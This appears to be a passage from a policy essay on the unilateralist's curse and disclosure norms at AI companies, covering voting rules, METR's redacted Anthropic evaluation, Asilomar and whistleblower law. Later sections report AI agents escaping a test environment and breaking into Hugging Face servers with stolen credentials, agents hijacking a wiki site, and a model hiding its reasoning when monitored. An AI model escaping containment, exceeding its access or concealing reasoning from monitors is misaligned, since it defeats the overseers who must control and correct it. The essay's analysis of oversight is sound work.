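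Anyone who wants to disclose an insight has a motive to explain away their colleagues' silence, and can easily attribute it to cowardice, greed or contracts. One safeguard is to estimate, before forming a view about the disclosure, how many colleagues would have kept quiet whatever its merits. Another is to look at people who face fewer constraints, such as retirees or those with no shares in the company. An anonymous poll of the team would show more directly whether members are silent because they fear the consequences for the world or for themselves, but it would require them to communicate.

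## Deference norms: reviewers, votes and vetoes

Team members who can safely talk to one another can compare evidence or agree on who will decide, so they don't have to guess what a colleague's silence means. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation. Under this principle, such people should become less likely to take or block a step alone. The reduction should be just large enough that, if everyone in such situations made it, the curse would, on average, no longer cause too many initiatives or too few.

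Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to satisfy the principle. People can deliberate together, sharing data and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. They can adjust their beliefs, as the researcher does by asking what it would mean if everyone else stayed silent. Or they can defer in action while keeping their own opinion, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Fermi did this in 1939 when he accepted the majority's wish to hold back the neutron papers.

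When deliberation works, it removes the most error. If five people with the standard errors of the earlier examples pooled their estimates and acted on the average, they would make a disclosure worth −1 only 1.3% of the time. But deliberation can be slow, the people involved may not know who the others are, and telling them may itself be the disclosure in dispute. Well-briefed people also often still disagree.

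Deference in action is less demanding, because nobody has to be persuaded that they are wrong. It also doesn't depend on a particular moral theory. Someone who thinks an act is right if the most beneficial set of rules allows it could treat deference as a moral rule, while others could treat it as a practical guide to serving the common good.

### Five people and four rules

Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person would remove the curse. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest person decide, though they don't expect people to adopt this rule. The tallest person is as likely to be too cautious as too bold, so the group would no longer lean towards action, but the rule doesn't protect against that person's own mistakes.

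The table compares this rule with three other rules when five people each estimate the value of a disclosure with an independent, normally distributed error.

| Who decides | Harmful disclosure made (*V* = −1) | Beneficial disclosure made (*V* = +1) | Average value if both cases are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may disclose | 58% | almost 100% | 0.21 |
| One person decides | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
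| A majority decides | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% | 0.21 |

A majority vote scores close to 0.5, which is what a group that always knew the truth would score. The vote in effect uses the middle of the five estimates, which one wildly optimistic person can't shift very far.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three more practical norms. The simplest is to defer to existing laws and customs wherever the curse would disappear if everyone did so. In 2003, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse. The procedures were not legally binding, but journals may have reduced the curse by following them. This norm is easy to accept because people already respect existing institutions.

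Deferring to one's own institution doesn't coordinate decisions between institutions. If each country follows its own law, the country most favourable to a step will allow it. Companies have the same problem. Suppose five companies each have a five-person team that knows the same training method, and each team follows its own majority. Each team has only a 3% chance of making a harmful disclosure, but the chance that at least one will is 15%. A single vote of all 25 people would make that chance negligible.

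Under another norm, people call for a majority vote among those who could take the step, follow the result and encourage others to do the same. If they can't communicate, each can imagine the vote and act only if they think a majority would be in favour.

Imagining a vote helps only researchers who have some separate evidence of what their colleagues think, such as an earlier conversation. A researcher who thinks disclosure would do good and knows nothing about colleagues' opinions should expect most of them to agree, because colleagues are right more often than not. That researcher will disclose just as if there were no norm. If each person who favoured disclosure had an even chance of noticing that most colleagues were against it, the chance of a harmful disclosure would be about 34%, compared with 58% without the norm and 3% with a real vote.

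### When any reviewer can block

People often cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason for reviewers to screen sensitive work before publication. Whether it supports a review board depends on how the board decides. If any of five members can block a paper, the board stops nearly everything harmful, but also 58% of the papers worth publishing. With ten members, that share would rise to 82%.

A reviewer who blocks a paper that everyone else would publish makes the same kind of mistake as an author who publishes what everyone else would withhold. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an equally strong argument against both, and it can't justify giving every reviewer a veto. Someone who wants to protect a company or a reputation may still cite the curse to justify a veto, because a veto looks like caution.

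A board can be cautious without giving each member a veto. If it took two objections to block a paper, a five-person board would pass 82% of beneficial papers and 0.3% of harmful ones. Which rule is best depends on the ratio of the harm a harmful disclosure would do to the good a beneficial one would do. If members' error rates stay the same, a simple majority is best up to a ratio of about five, the two-objection rule from there to about 150, and individual vetoes only above that.

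Someone who thinks publishing a training method could lead to human extinction may believe the ratio is far above 150. But the method might also help safety researchers prevent extinction, and then blocking it could do as much harm as releasing it.

Some online forums let readers vote a post up or down after it appears. A low score can help correct a bad argument about timelines, since readers who see it will take the argument less seriously. Voting can't undo the release of a working method, because rivals can copy the method before the votes come in. Voters may also fail to recognise the danger unless an expert explains it, and the explanation would draw attention to the most dangerous part.

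### People who ignore the vote

A veto or a vote restrains only those who accept it. If five people follow their majority vote but a sixth who also knows the method decides alone, the chance of a harmful disclosure rises from 3% to about 18%. With five such outsiders, it rises to 59%, slightly higher than if only the original five had known the method and each had decided alone.

The vote still does some good, because without it six people acting separately would make the harmful disclosure 65% of the time, and ten would make it 82%. But once a few outsiders know the method, recruiting one of them into the vote does more to prevent disclosure than improving the procedure for those who have already agreed to it.

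Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to vote and obey the result, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that letting the fifth nation influence the others without making the same sacrifice may be unfair, and that excluding it could encourage nations to comply. In this example, excluding it would not change the outcome. If the fifth nation is in favour, it acts anyway. If it is against, three of the other four must be in favour for the project to go ahead, whether or not the fifth has a vote.

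Holding a vote on whether to disclose a secret also means sharing it with people who could disclose it even if they lose the vote. Suppose the researcher is the only person who knows the method and would wrongly disclose it 16% of the time. Consulting four others and obeying the majority cuts this to 3% if everyone complies. If each of the four had a one in four chance of disclosing it anyway after losing the vote, the total risk would be about 16% again. Some might also leak the method later for other reasons, and the more people know a secret, the sooner it is likely to get out.

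The researcher could reduce this risk by describing the method only in general terms. If a technique makes training much cheaper, a colleague doesn't need to know how it works to say whether it should stay secret. The answer will be less reliable, though, if the danger depends on the details.

### Mistakes the voters share

Voting averages out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone makes. If half the variance in each person's error came from a shared source, a majority of five voters would approve the harmful disclosure 11% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. With a thousand voters who shared that source of error, the majority would still approve it about 8% of the time.

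Members of an AI laboratory's research team share evidence and were hired by the same managers. Most of them also chose to work on AGI, which suggests that they are more hopeful about it than the average person. One reviewer from outside the laboratory may therefore improve the decision more than several additional colleagues. Safety researchers who know one another well may likewise share an exaggerated fear of publication, so a unanimous vote in either group is weaker evidence than it seems.

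### Who should vote

Under Bostrom and colleagues' voting norms, everyone who could take the step gets a vote, partly because such people are often easy to identify. But this can leave out those who thought hardest about the danger. Suppose 20 laboratories consider developing a harmful method, and the three that misjudge it go ahead. Only those three can now disclose it, so a vote among people able to disclose would include the three most optimistic laboratories and exclude the 17 that held back because they saw the danger.

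One alternative is to include anyone with enough expertise to judge the consequences. For a training method, that might mean safety researchers and security specialists as well as engineers. Another is to include everyone affected. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which three people could take a step and two of them favour it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect think it harmful. Letting those two decide seems hard to defend morally, even if they are better informed.

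They leave the matter open. A claim about AGI timelines is easy to debate in public, since the debate reveals little beyond what Hassabis has already told a newspaper. AGI would affect everyone, but the public can't vote on whether to release a secret method without learning something about it. Elected representatives could decide in private on the public's behalf, if the people holding the information were willing to share it with them.

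### Telling some people, or telling part of it

Someone who knows a dangerous result has options between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing. They can share it with a few trusted reviewers, brief a government in private, or publish the conclusion without the details. Each option is meant to warn people without helping a rival.

In late 2011, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that journals publish the conclusions of two studies that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but leave out the methods, which officials could share with people who needed them. Removing details from a paper is easy, but sharing them only with the right people requires an institution that can keep them secret. Nobody had a workable system for deciding who those people were or for delivering the details safely. In March 2012, the board reconsidered revised versions of the papers and supported publishing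 both in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to six.

AI companies have started to use outside evaluators as such an institution. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It announced in October that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access. METR's assessment the following month was the first major test of how much evidence the public would get.

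### What METR saw and what it published

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes measurements from the main stages of training, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

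*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR's access was limited, since Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

METR based its headline estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, partly on evidence it could publish. The main public measurement was a combined benchmark score adapted from an Epoch AI index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either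 Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

The published evidence is therefore compatible with either a large acceleration or almost none. METR had seen evidence that was not published, and most of its team settled on a figure of about two.

| Subject | What METR published | What Anthropic redacted |
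|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | About twice the earlier rate, and the benchmark analysis | Key intermediate measurements and estimates of progress in algorithms |
| AI's contribution | Probably most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% | METR's reasons for giving AI the credit |
| What might slow progress | No bottleneck found | Details of the possible bottlenecks |
| Future models | No forecast | Details of the company's forecasts |

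METR did publish some of its reasoning about what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

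### Why Anthropic redacted the rest

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on X, according to Brinsa. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. But he said that Anthropic had commercial reasons to protect the details, and that rivals could use them to speed up their own work.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's work in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White gave the same two reasons as McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

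Members of Parliament don't train AI models, so a confidential briefing is less likely to help rivals than publication is, though each additional reader is another possible source of a leak. But Anthropic had already accepted that risk with METR's team, and an elected committee has a better claim than METR to represent the people affected. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting a report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which would take the decision about who reads it away from the company.

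The redactions hid research directions better than they hid evidence about timelines. Cotra (2026) argued from the public version, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The redactions would have done little to reassure anyone who feared the effect of short timelines on investors or governments.

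Rivals also learned something from the conclusion. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. This was a direction claim in favour of automating research, but rivals probably learned little from it, because Anthropic had been saying publicly that its models helped to develop their successors. The redacted measurements might have shown which kinds of automation worked best, which would have saved a rival more time.

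### What readers could no longer check

A reader of the public version can repeat some of the reasoning about benchmarks but can't tell why METR preferred two to 1.4, why it gave AI most of the credit, or whether it overlooked a bottleneck. The bottlenecks matter most for predicting AGI. If experiments soon have to wait for scarce computing power, the doubled rate of progress may last only a few months, but without such a limit it may rise further. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

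There are some reasons to trust that judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the evidence must have been strong enough to change their minds. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it marked where redactions mattered. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason to soften its criticism.

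An evaluator who sees both the private and public versions of a document can also warn readers when the public one misleads them. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called it more likely too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

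This kind of check predates the November assessment. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, it saw redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further nonpublic evidence.

An evaluator's verdict is a single judgement, however careful the evaluator is. If a thousand outside scientists accept METR's figure because they can't see the evidence, they repeat any mistake METR made, and their agreement gives no further reason to trust the figure. If they could see the evidence, some would make different mistakes, and comparing their conclusions could expose any that METR had made.

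In September, six weeks before the assessment appeared, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) made the general case for publishing evidence. Publication would let outside scientists contribute and tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. It would also let companies copy one another's safety practices, which they learn about mainly from public documents because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Cotra accepted that evaluators would have to redact some intellectual property.

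Publication lets rivals learn from one another. Cotra sees this as an advantage and Anthropic sees it as a danger, and both can be right because they have different information in mind. Rivals might learn how to monitor their models for sabotage, which would make them safer, or how to automate their experiments, which would make them faster. Some information is both helpful and risky to publish. For example, an estimate of which research tasks AI can already do alone would help outsiders judge how near AGI is, but it would also show competitors what to automate next.

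Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and METR could object but not overrule it. Anthropic may have been right about every redaction, but it had a commercial interest in the decisions. A small panel that included people with no stake in the company could read disputed passages in confidence and vote on whether to redact them. More people would see the sensitive material, but far fewer than if it were published, and readers would no longer have to take the company's word that a passage was dangerous.

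### Asilomar

American microbiologists once stopped potentially dangerous work until they could decide about it together. By 1974 they had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Many laboratories could do such experiments, so the most optimistic one might have gone ahead and made the decision for everyone.

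In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California reached broad agreement on guidelines for resuming the research. Most of the roughly 140 attendees were biologists. The guidelines matched precautions to each experiment's estimated risk, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and postponed the most dangerous experiments.

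Szilard's group had proposed its pact by cable to people who doubted that others would keep it. Berg's group made a request that was easier to accept, a short pause on only some experiments, with a meeting at the end. Biologists could still discuss the work, so they could argue openly about the danger. A laboratory that broke the moratorium would probably have wanted to publish its results, which would have exposed it.

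An AI company could secretly train a model during a moratorium and profit from it without publishing anything, so rivals would want evidence that everyone had stopped. Evaluators with inside access could supply some of that evidence. METR could do this only if companies let it check how they used their computing power, and Anthropic dropped a check of that kind in 2026.

Asilomar also left the decision mostly to the people who wanted to do the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments planned at Harvard and appointed a board of local residents to examine them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with additional safeguards, so residents with no career in biology reached a conclusion fairly close to the scientists' own. They could question both sides in public because the technique had already been published.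 A board considering an unpublished training method would have to meet in private, and any member could then disclose it.

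## Whether deference silences people who ought to speak

The Cambridge residents' decision still looks sensible, but majorities have often been wrong about people who acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own principle of conformity. They write that, historically, it is "not at all clear" that universal adoption of the principle would have done more good than harm. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed and existing institutions tried to suppress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay against the principle, points out that the 2013 version of their paper also mentioned Galileo. In that version, Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the principle might seem to require him to obey the Catholic Church and stop arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

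The 2016 version drops Galileo but discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the papers, he would apparently have had to conclude that they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this might seem undesirable.

Ellsberg was more careful than this summary suggests. He spent over a year trying to get members of Congress to release the papers before giving them to *The New York Times*. He also held back four volumes about peace negotiations to avoid disrupting the talks. His colleagues would probably have voted against even this limited disclosure.

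### Replies to the objection

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember unilateral action too favorably because its successes were rarer than its failures but more spectacular. Suppose that of 100 people who acted alone, five each did 20 units of good and 95 each did two units of harm. The net result is 100 − 190 = −90 units. Someone who remembered all five successes but only five of the failures would calculate +90.

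The historical record also leaves out many failures of deference, because people who had a good idea and dropped it when their colleagues disagreed rarely get biographies. We can't tell from history which of the two omissions is larger.

Another reply is that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote among more people. The public had a stake in the war, and by 1971 polls found that most Americans considered it a mistake, so many might have voted for the leak. But people who want to disclose something can usually think of a group that would agree with them, so they should choose the voters before guessing the result.

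A commenter on the essay argued that the model never applied to Ellsberg, because it assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in the policies the papers exposed. Their silence may have reflected loyalty or self-protection. If so, a vote among them would have counted those motives as judgements about the public interest.

This reply also applies to several of the essay's other heroes. Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, did not share an aim with the people they defied. Ignaz Semmelweis is a harder case for defenders of deference, because his colleagues also wanted their patients to live. In 1847 he made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate fell from about 18% to about 2%, yet many of his colleagues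 rejected his explanation. However, Semmelweis could try his idea in one clinic and stop if it failed, which someone who posts a training method can't do.

The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but claims that people widely understand its dangers and that well-meaning individuals rarely cause them. Joliot's 1939 publications are a counterexample, since he released the neutron results when most physicists still thought a bomb was remote. Another commenter argued that past inventors mostly changed when a technology arrived, whereas some future inventions could end human history or make humanity much safer. A third replied that people in every age could have said the same.

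### When people already hold back

The essay mainly argues that people already have many reasons not to act alone. They like to agree with those around them, they are loyal to friends, and dissenters may lose funding, promotion or their freedom. Working out a better way of doing things is also hard. A norm of deference would add another reason and could stop people from acting when they should.

The five-person example shows when this would happen. Each person's estimate has the usual random error, but a person now discloses only if the estimate is above a threshold. Fear of punishment raises the threshold, while hope of fame or money lowers it.

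| Existing pressure on each person | Bar | Harmful disclosure made (*V* = −1) | Beneficial disclosure made (*V* = +1) | Average value if both cases are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for disclosing | −1 | 97% | almost 100% | 0.02 |
| None | 0 | 58% | almost 100% | 0.21 |
| Some fear of disclosing | 1 | 11% | 97% | 0.43 |
| Strong fear | 2 | 0.7% | 58% | 0.29 |
| Very strong fear | 3 | 0.02% | 11% | 0.05 |

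A deference norm that raised everyone's bar by 1 would move the group down one row. This would double the average value for people under no pressure, cut it by a third for people who already had some fear of disclosing, and eliminate most of it for people with strong fear.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the curse can be real even if other pressures outweigh it. In the row for strong fear, five people are still about five times as likely as one person to make the harmful disclosure. But they also make the beneficial one 58% of the time, compared with 16% for one person, so having more people able to act is an advantage here. The curse could therefore have benefited humanity overall by offsetting the timidity of scholars who deferred too much to authority. Bostrom and colleagues accept that following their principle would make the problem worse in a group that already leans against acting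 alone.

The essay's argument therefore succeeds against a norm that applies equally to everyone. It leaves open whether a particular group needs one, which depends on the pressures its members are under.

### Which way the pressures run in AI

Employees of AI companies risk the most by speaking publicly. Former OpenAI staff who had agreed never to criticise the company could not acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories gave few details, which one would expect if the agreements prevented disclosure.

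Research staff can face limits on what they publish even when no scandal is involved. Miles Brundage cited such limits as one reason he left OpenAI in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The same employees can profit by taking what they know to a rival. California, where many of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop staff from joining a competitor. Employees who leave may not take code or secret documents, but they still remember which experiments worked. The pressures on employees suppress warnings more than the spread of methods, because an engineer may lose a career by telling a newspaper about a danger but may get a large pay rise by bringing a rival the right instincts about training.

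Executives have more freedom because they help to decide what their companies publish. They are probably too willing to make bold timeline claims, which can attract investors, recruits and newspaper coverage, and too reluctant to disclose anything embarrassing. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site but didn't disclose it until independent researchers did (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Executives also want to keep valuable methods secret for commercial reasons, so a deference norm would discourage disclosures that they already have reason to avoid.

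Academics are rewarded for being first, and a scientist who withholds a discovery may lose the credit to someone else. Bostrom and colleagues think that modern science may have little or no bias against acting alone, which would make the curse a greater danger there than in the past. Academic AI researchers who find a powerful training method are probably among the cases where a deference norm helps most. They are less eager to speak when the subject could damage their reputations, as predictions of imminent AGI once did.

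Forecasters have few secrets to protect and need to publish to be useful. A startling date for AGI brings attention, but a forecaster whose predictions are scored also has a reason to be accurate. Deference could do harm by making forecasts less independent. One commenter on the essay advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A forecaster following this advice would publish the date they believed even if the rest of the panel disagreed, but would consult others before revealing an unpublished method that supported it.

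### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and some people took the dismissals as proof that the company punishes those who warn the public.

OpenAI had revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate for six days, which critics complained was too short. A letter from Representative Casar's office cites the report that METR published on 26 August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it.

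OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not say what each person had done or connect the dismissals with METR.

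Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

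Wang's case seems to have had little to do with outside groups. OpenAI told her the problem was her access to an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

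By 9 October the public still didn't know what information the company thought Korbak and Balesni had mishandled, who had received it, or whether its release could have done any harm. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That could mean details that would help a rival or a hacker, or facts that METR needed to understand the break-in. The public also didn't know whether the company had written down the rules it described as clear.

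This makes the case a poor example of the unilateralist's curse. If OpenAI is right, the three put their own judgement above the company's procedures. By their own account, Korbak and Balesni had the approval they thought they needed, and Wang disclosed nothing to anyone outside the company. If that is true, all three were deferring to OpenAI when it dismissed them. The available evidence doesn't show which account is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ for each of the three.

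The effect on their former colleagues depends less on who is right. Employees who don't know what the three did can't tell how to avoid being dismissed themselves, so the cautious ones will share less with everybody. In the five-person example, moving from some fear to strong fear cuts beneficial disclosures from 97% to 58% and harmful ones from 11% to under 1%. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if all three dismissals were justified. They also feared that the company might use the case to justify giving METR less access, although Sam Altman had promised in September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees.

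### What the law protects

An AI worker's legal protection depends mainly on whom they tell. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, wrote on X that California law protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private group. Nolan reports that Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

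California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, follows this pattern. It protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

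An older California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. Federal law gives people immunity when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect AI workers who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

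The European Union goes further by bringing breaches of its AI Act under its whistleblower directive, which can protect someone who goes public. The person must usually have reported the breach to the authorities first and received no adequate response, but may go public immediately if they have good reason to think the breach poses an imminent danger to the public.

These laws give little protection to the researcher who predicts AGI within two years. A prediction isn't a breach, and nobody is likely to treat it as a specific danger without evidence about what the company is doing. The researcher may also fall outside the California Act, because developing a training method is a different job from assessing its risks. None of these laws would protect posting the method online, except perhaps in Europe if posting it were necessary to reveal a breach.

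The most important gap in whistleblower protection concerns dangers that are serious but legal. In the 2024 letter, which VentureBeat reproduced, the employees argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California has since met part of this request but left out the independent organisation.

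If the law protected disclosures to any private group that calls itself a safety organisation, the unilateralist's curse would return, because each employee could look for a recipient who wanted the information. Governments could avoid this by approving a short list of evaluators with secure systems and no stake in a rival company. An employee worried about a training method could then tell an expert privately, without first proving that the company had broken the law.

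### Who gains from secrecy

In all these channels, whoever decides what should stay secret may benefit from the secrecy. In "The Weapon of Openness", the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that people who work with secrets belong to a culture where access to deeper secrets brings higher status. Bostrom quotes his remark that for many insiders, such access is "the chief source of their power", so they naturally regard publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz thought openness strengthened a country even militarily, at least in peacetime.

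Applied to an AI company, this suggests that a vote among the people who know a method will be biased towards secrecy, because knowing it makes them valuable to their employer and to each other. A leaker may also have selfish motives, since a leak can bring fame. Neither side's self-interest proves that it has misjudged the danger. Bostrom adds that scholars tend to favour their own fields, so less prejudiced outsiders should help decide which research to promote.

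Outsiders can test a company's motives by looking at how it handles secrets that would embarrass it but teach rivals nothing. If it promptly publishes its accidents and withholds only its methods, they have some reason to believe that it withholds the methods for safety. OpenAI's delay in disclosing the wiki site incident counts against it, though the company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

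Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard": if people who care about truth hide it whenever that seems useful, they may weaken a fragile norm of honest reporting that everyone depends on. An employee who stays silent about a method is a small threat to that norm, but an executive who gives the public a later date than the one used in private planning is a larger one, because people who discover it will have reason to distrust the next warning.

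### A fact that helps both overseers and builders

A rule could encourage disclosures that inform oversight and discourage those that mainly help AI developers. Reports of an accident, a skipped safety test or a misleading public statement usually fall into the first group, and code and training settings into the second. The distinction fails for some of the most important facts about AI, including why a stronger model has become harder to supervise.

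On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) notes that the company described this more powerful model as "less monitorable" and disclosed signs that the model concealed its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. Developers rely on reading a model's chain of thought to catch it planning something harmful, so a regulator needs to know when that method stops working. Korbak had worked on finding the cause of the decline in monitorability.

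Suppose the cause was a design change that also made the model more capable. A regulator who knew this would realise that the problem was unlikely to be an accident the company would soon fix, and that competitors would be tempted to make the same change. A rival's engineers could read the same sentence as a direction claim, telling them they could improve their models by giving up readable reasoning.

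Even the bare announcement gives rivals a clue. Suppose a rival thought there was a 20% chance that such a change explained Astra's strength. If the rival expected a company to report reduced monitorability 90% of the time when this was the explanation and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement would raise its estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. OpenAI was still right to make the announcement, because people who used or regulated Astra needed to know that its chain of thought was a less reliable safeguard. The explanation is better suited to a confidential briefing.

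But briefing regulators wouldn't be enough for the work Balesni was doing. Korbak and colleagues wanted companies to agree not to develop architectures that people can't monitor, and they wrote that The Information's article about Astra had undermined this effort. Companies can't easily agree to avoid a design that none of them will describe, but a company that describes it shows the others what they might gain by cheating. They could instead agree on a result, such as a minimum share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor must catch by reading the model's reasoning. An evaluator could then test each model against that standard without telling the other companies how it was built.
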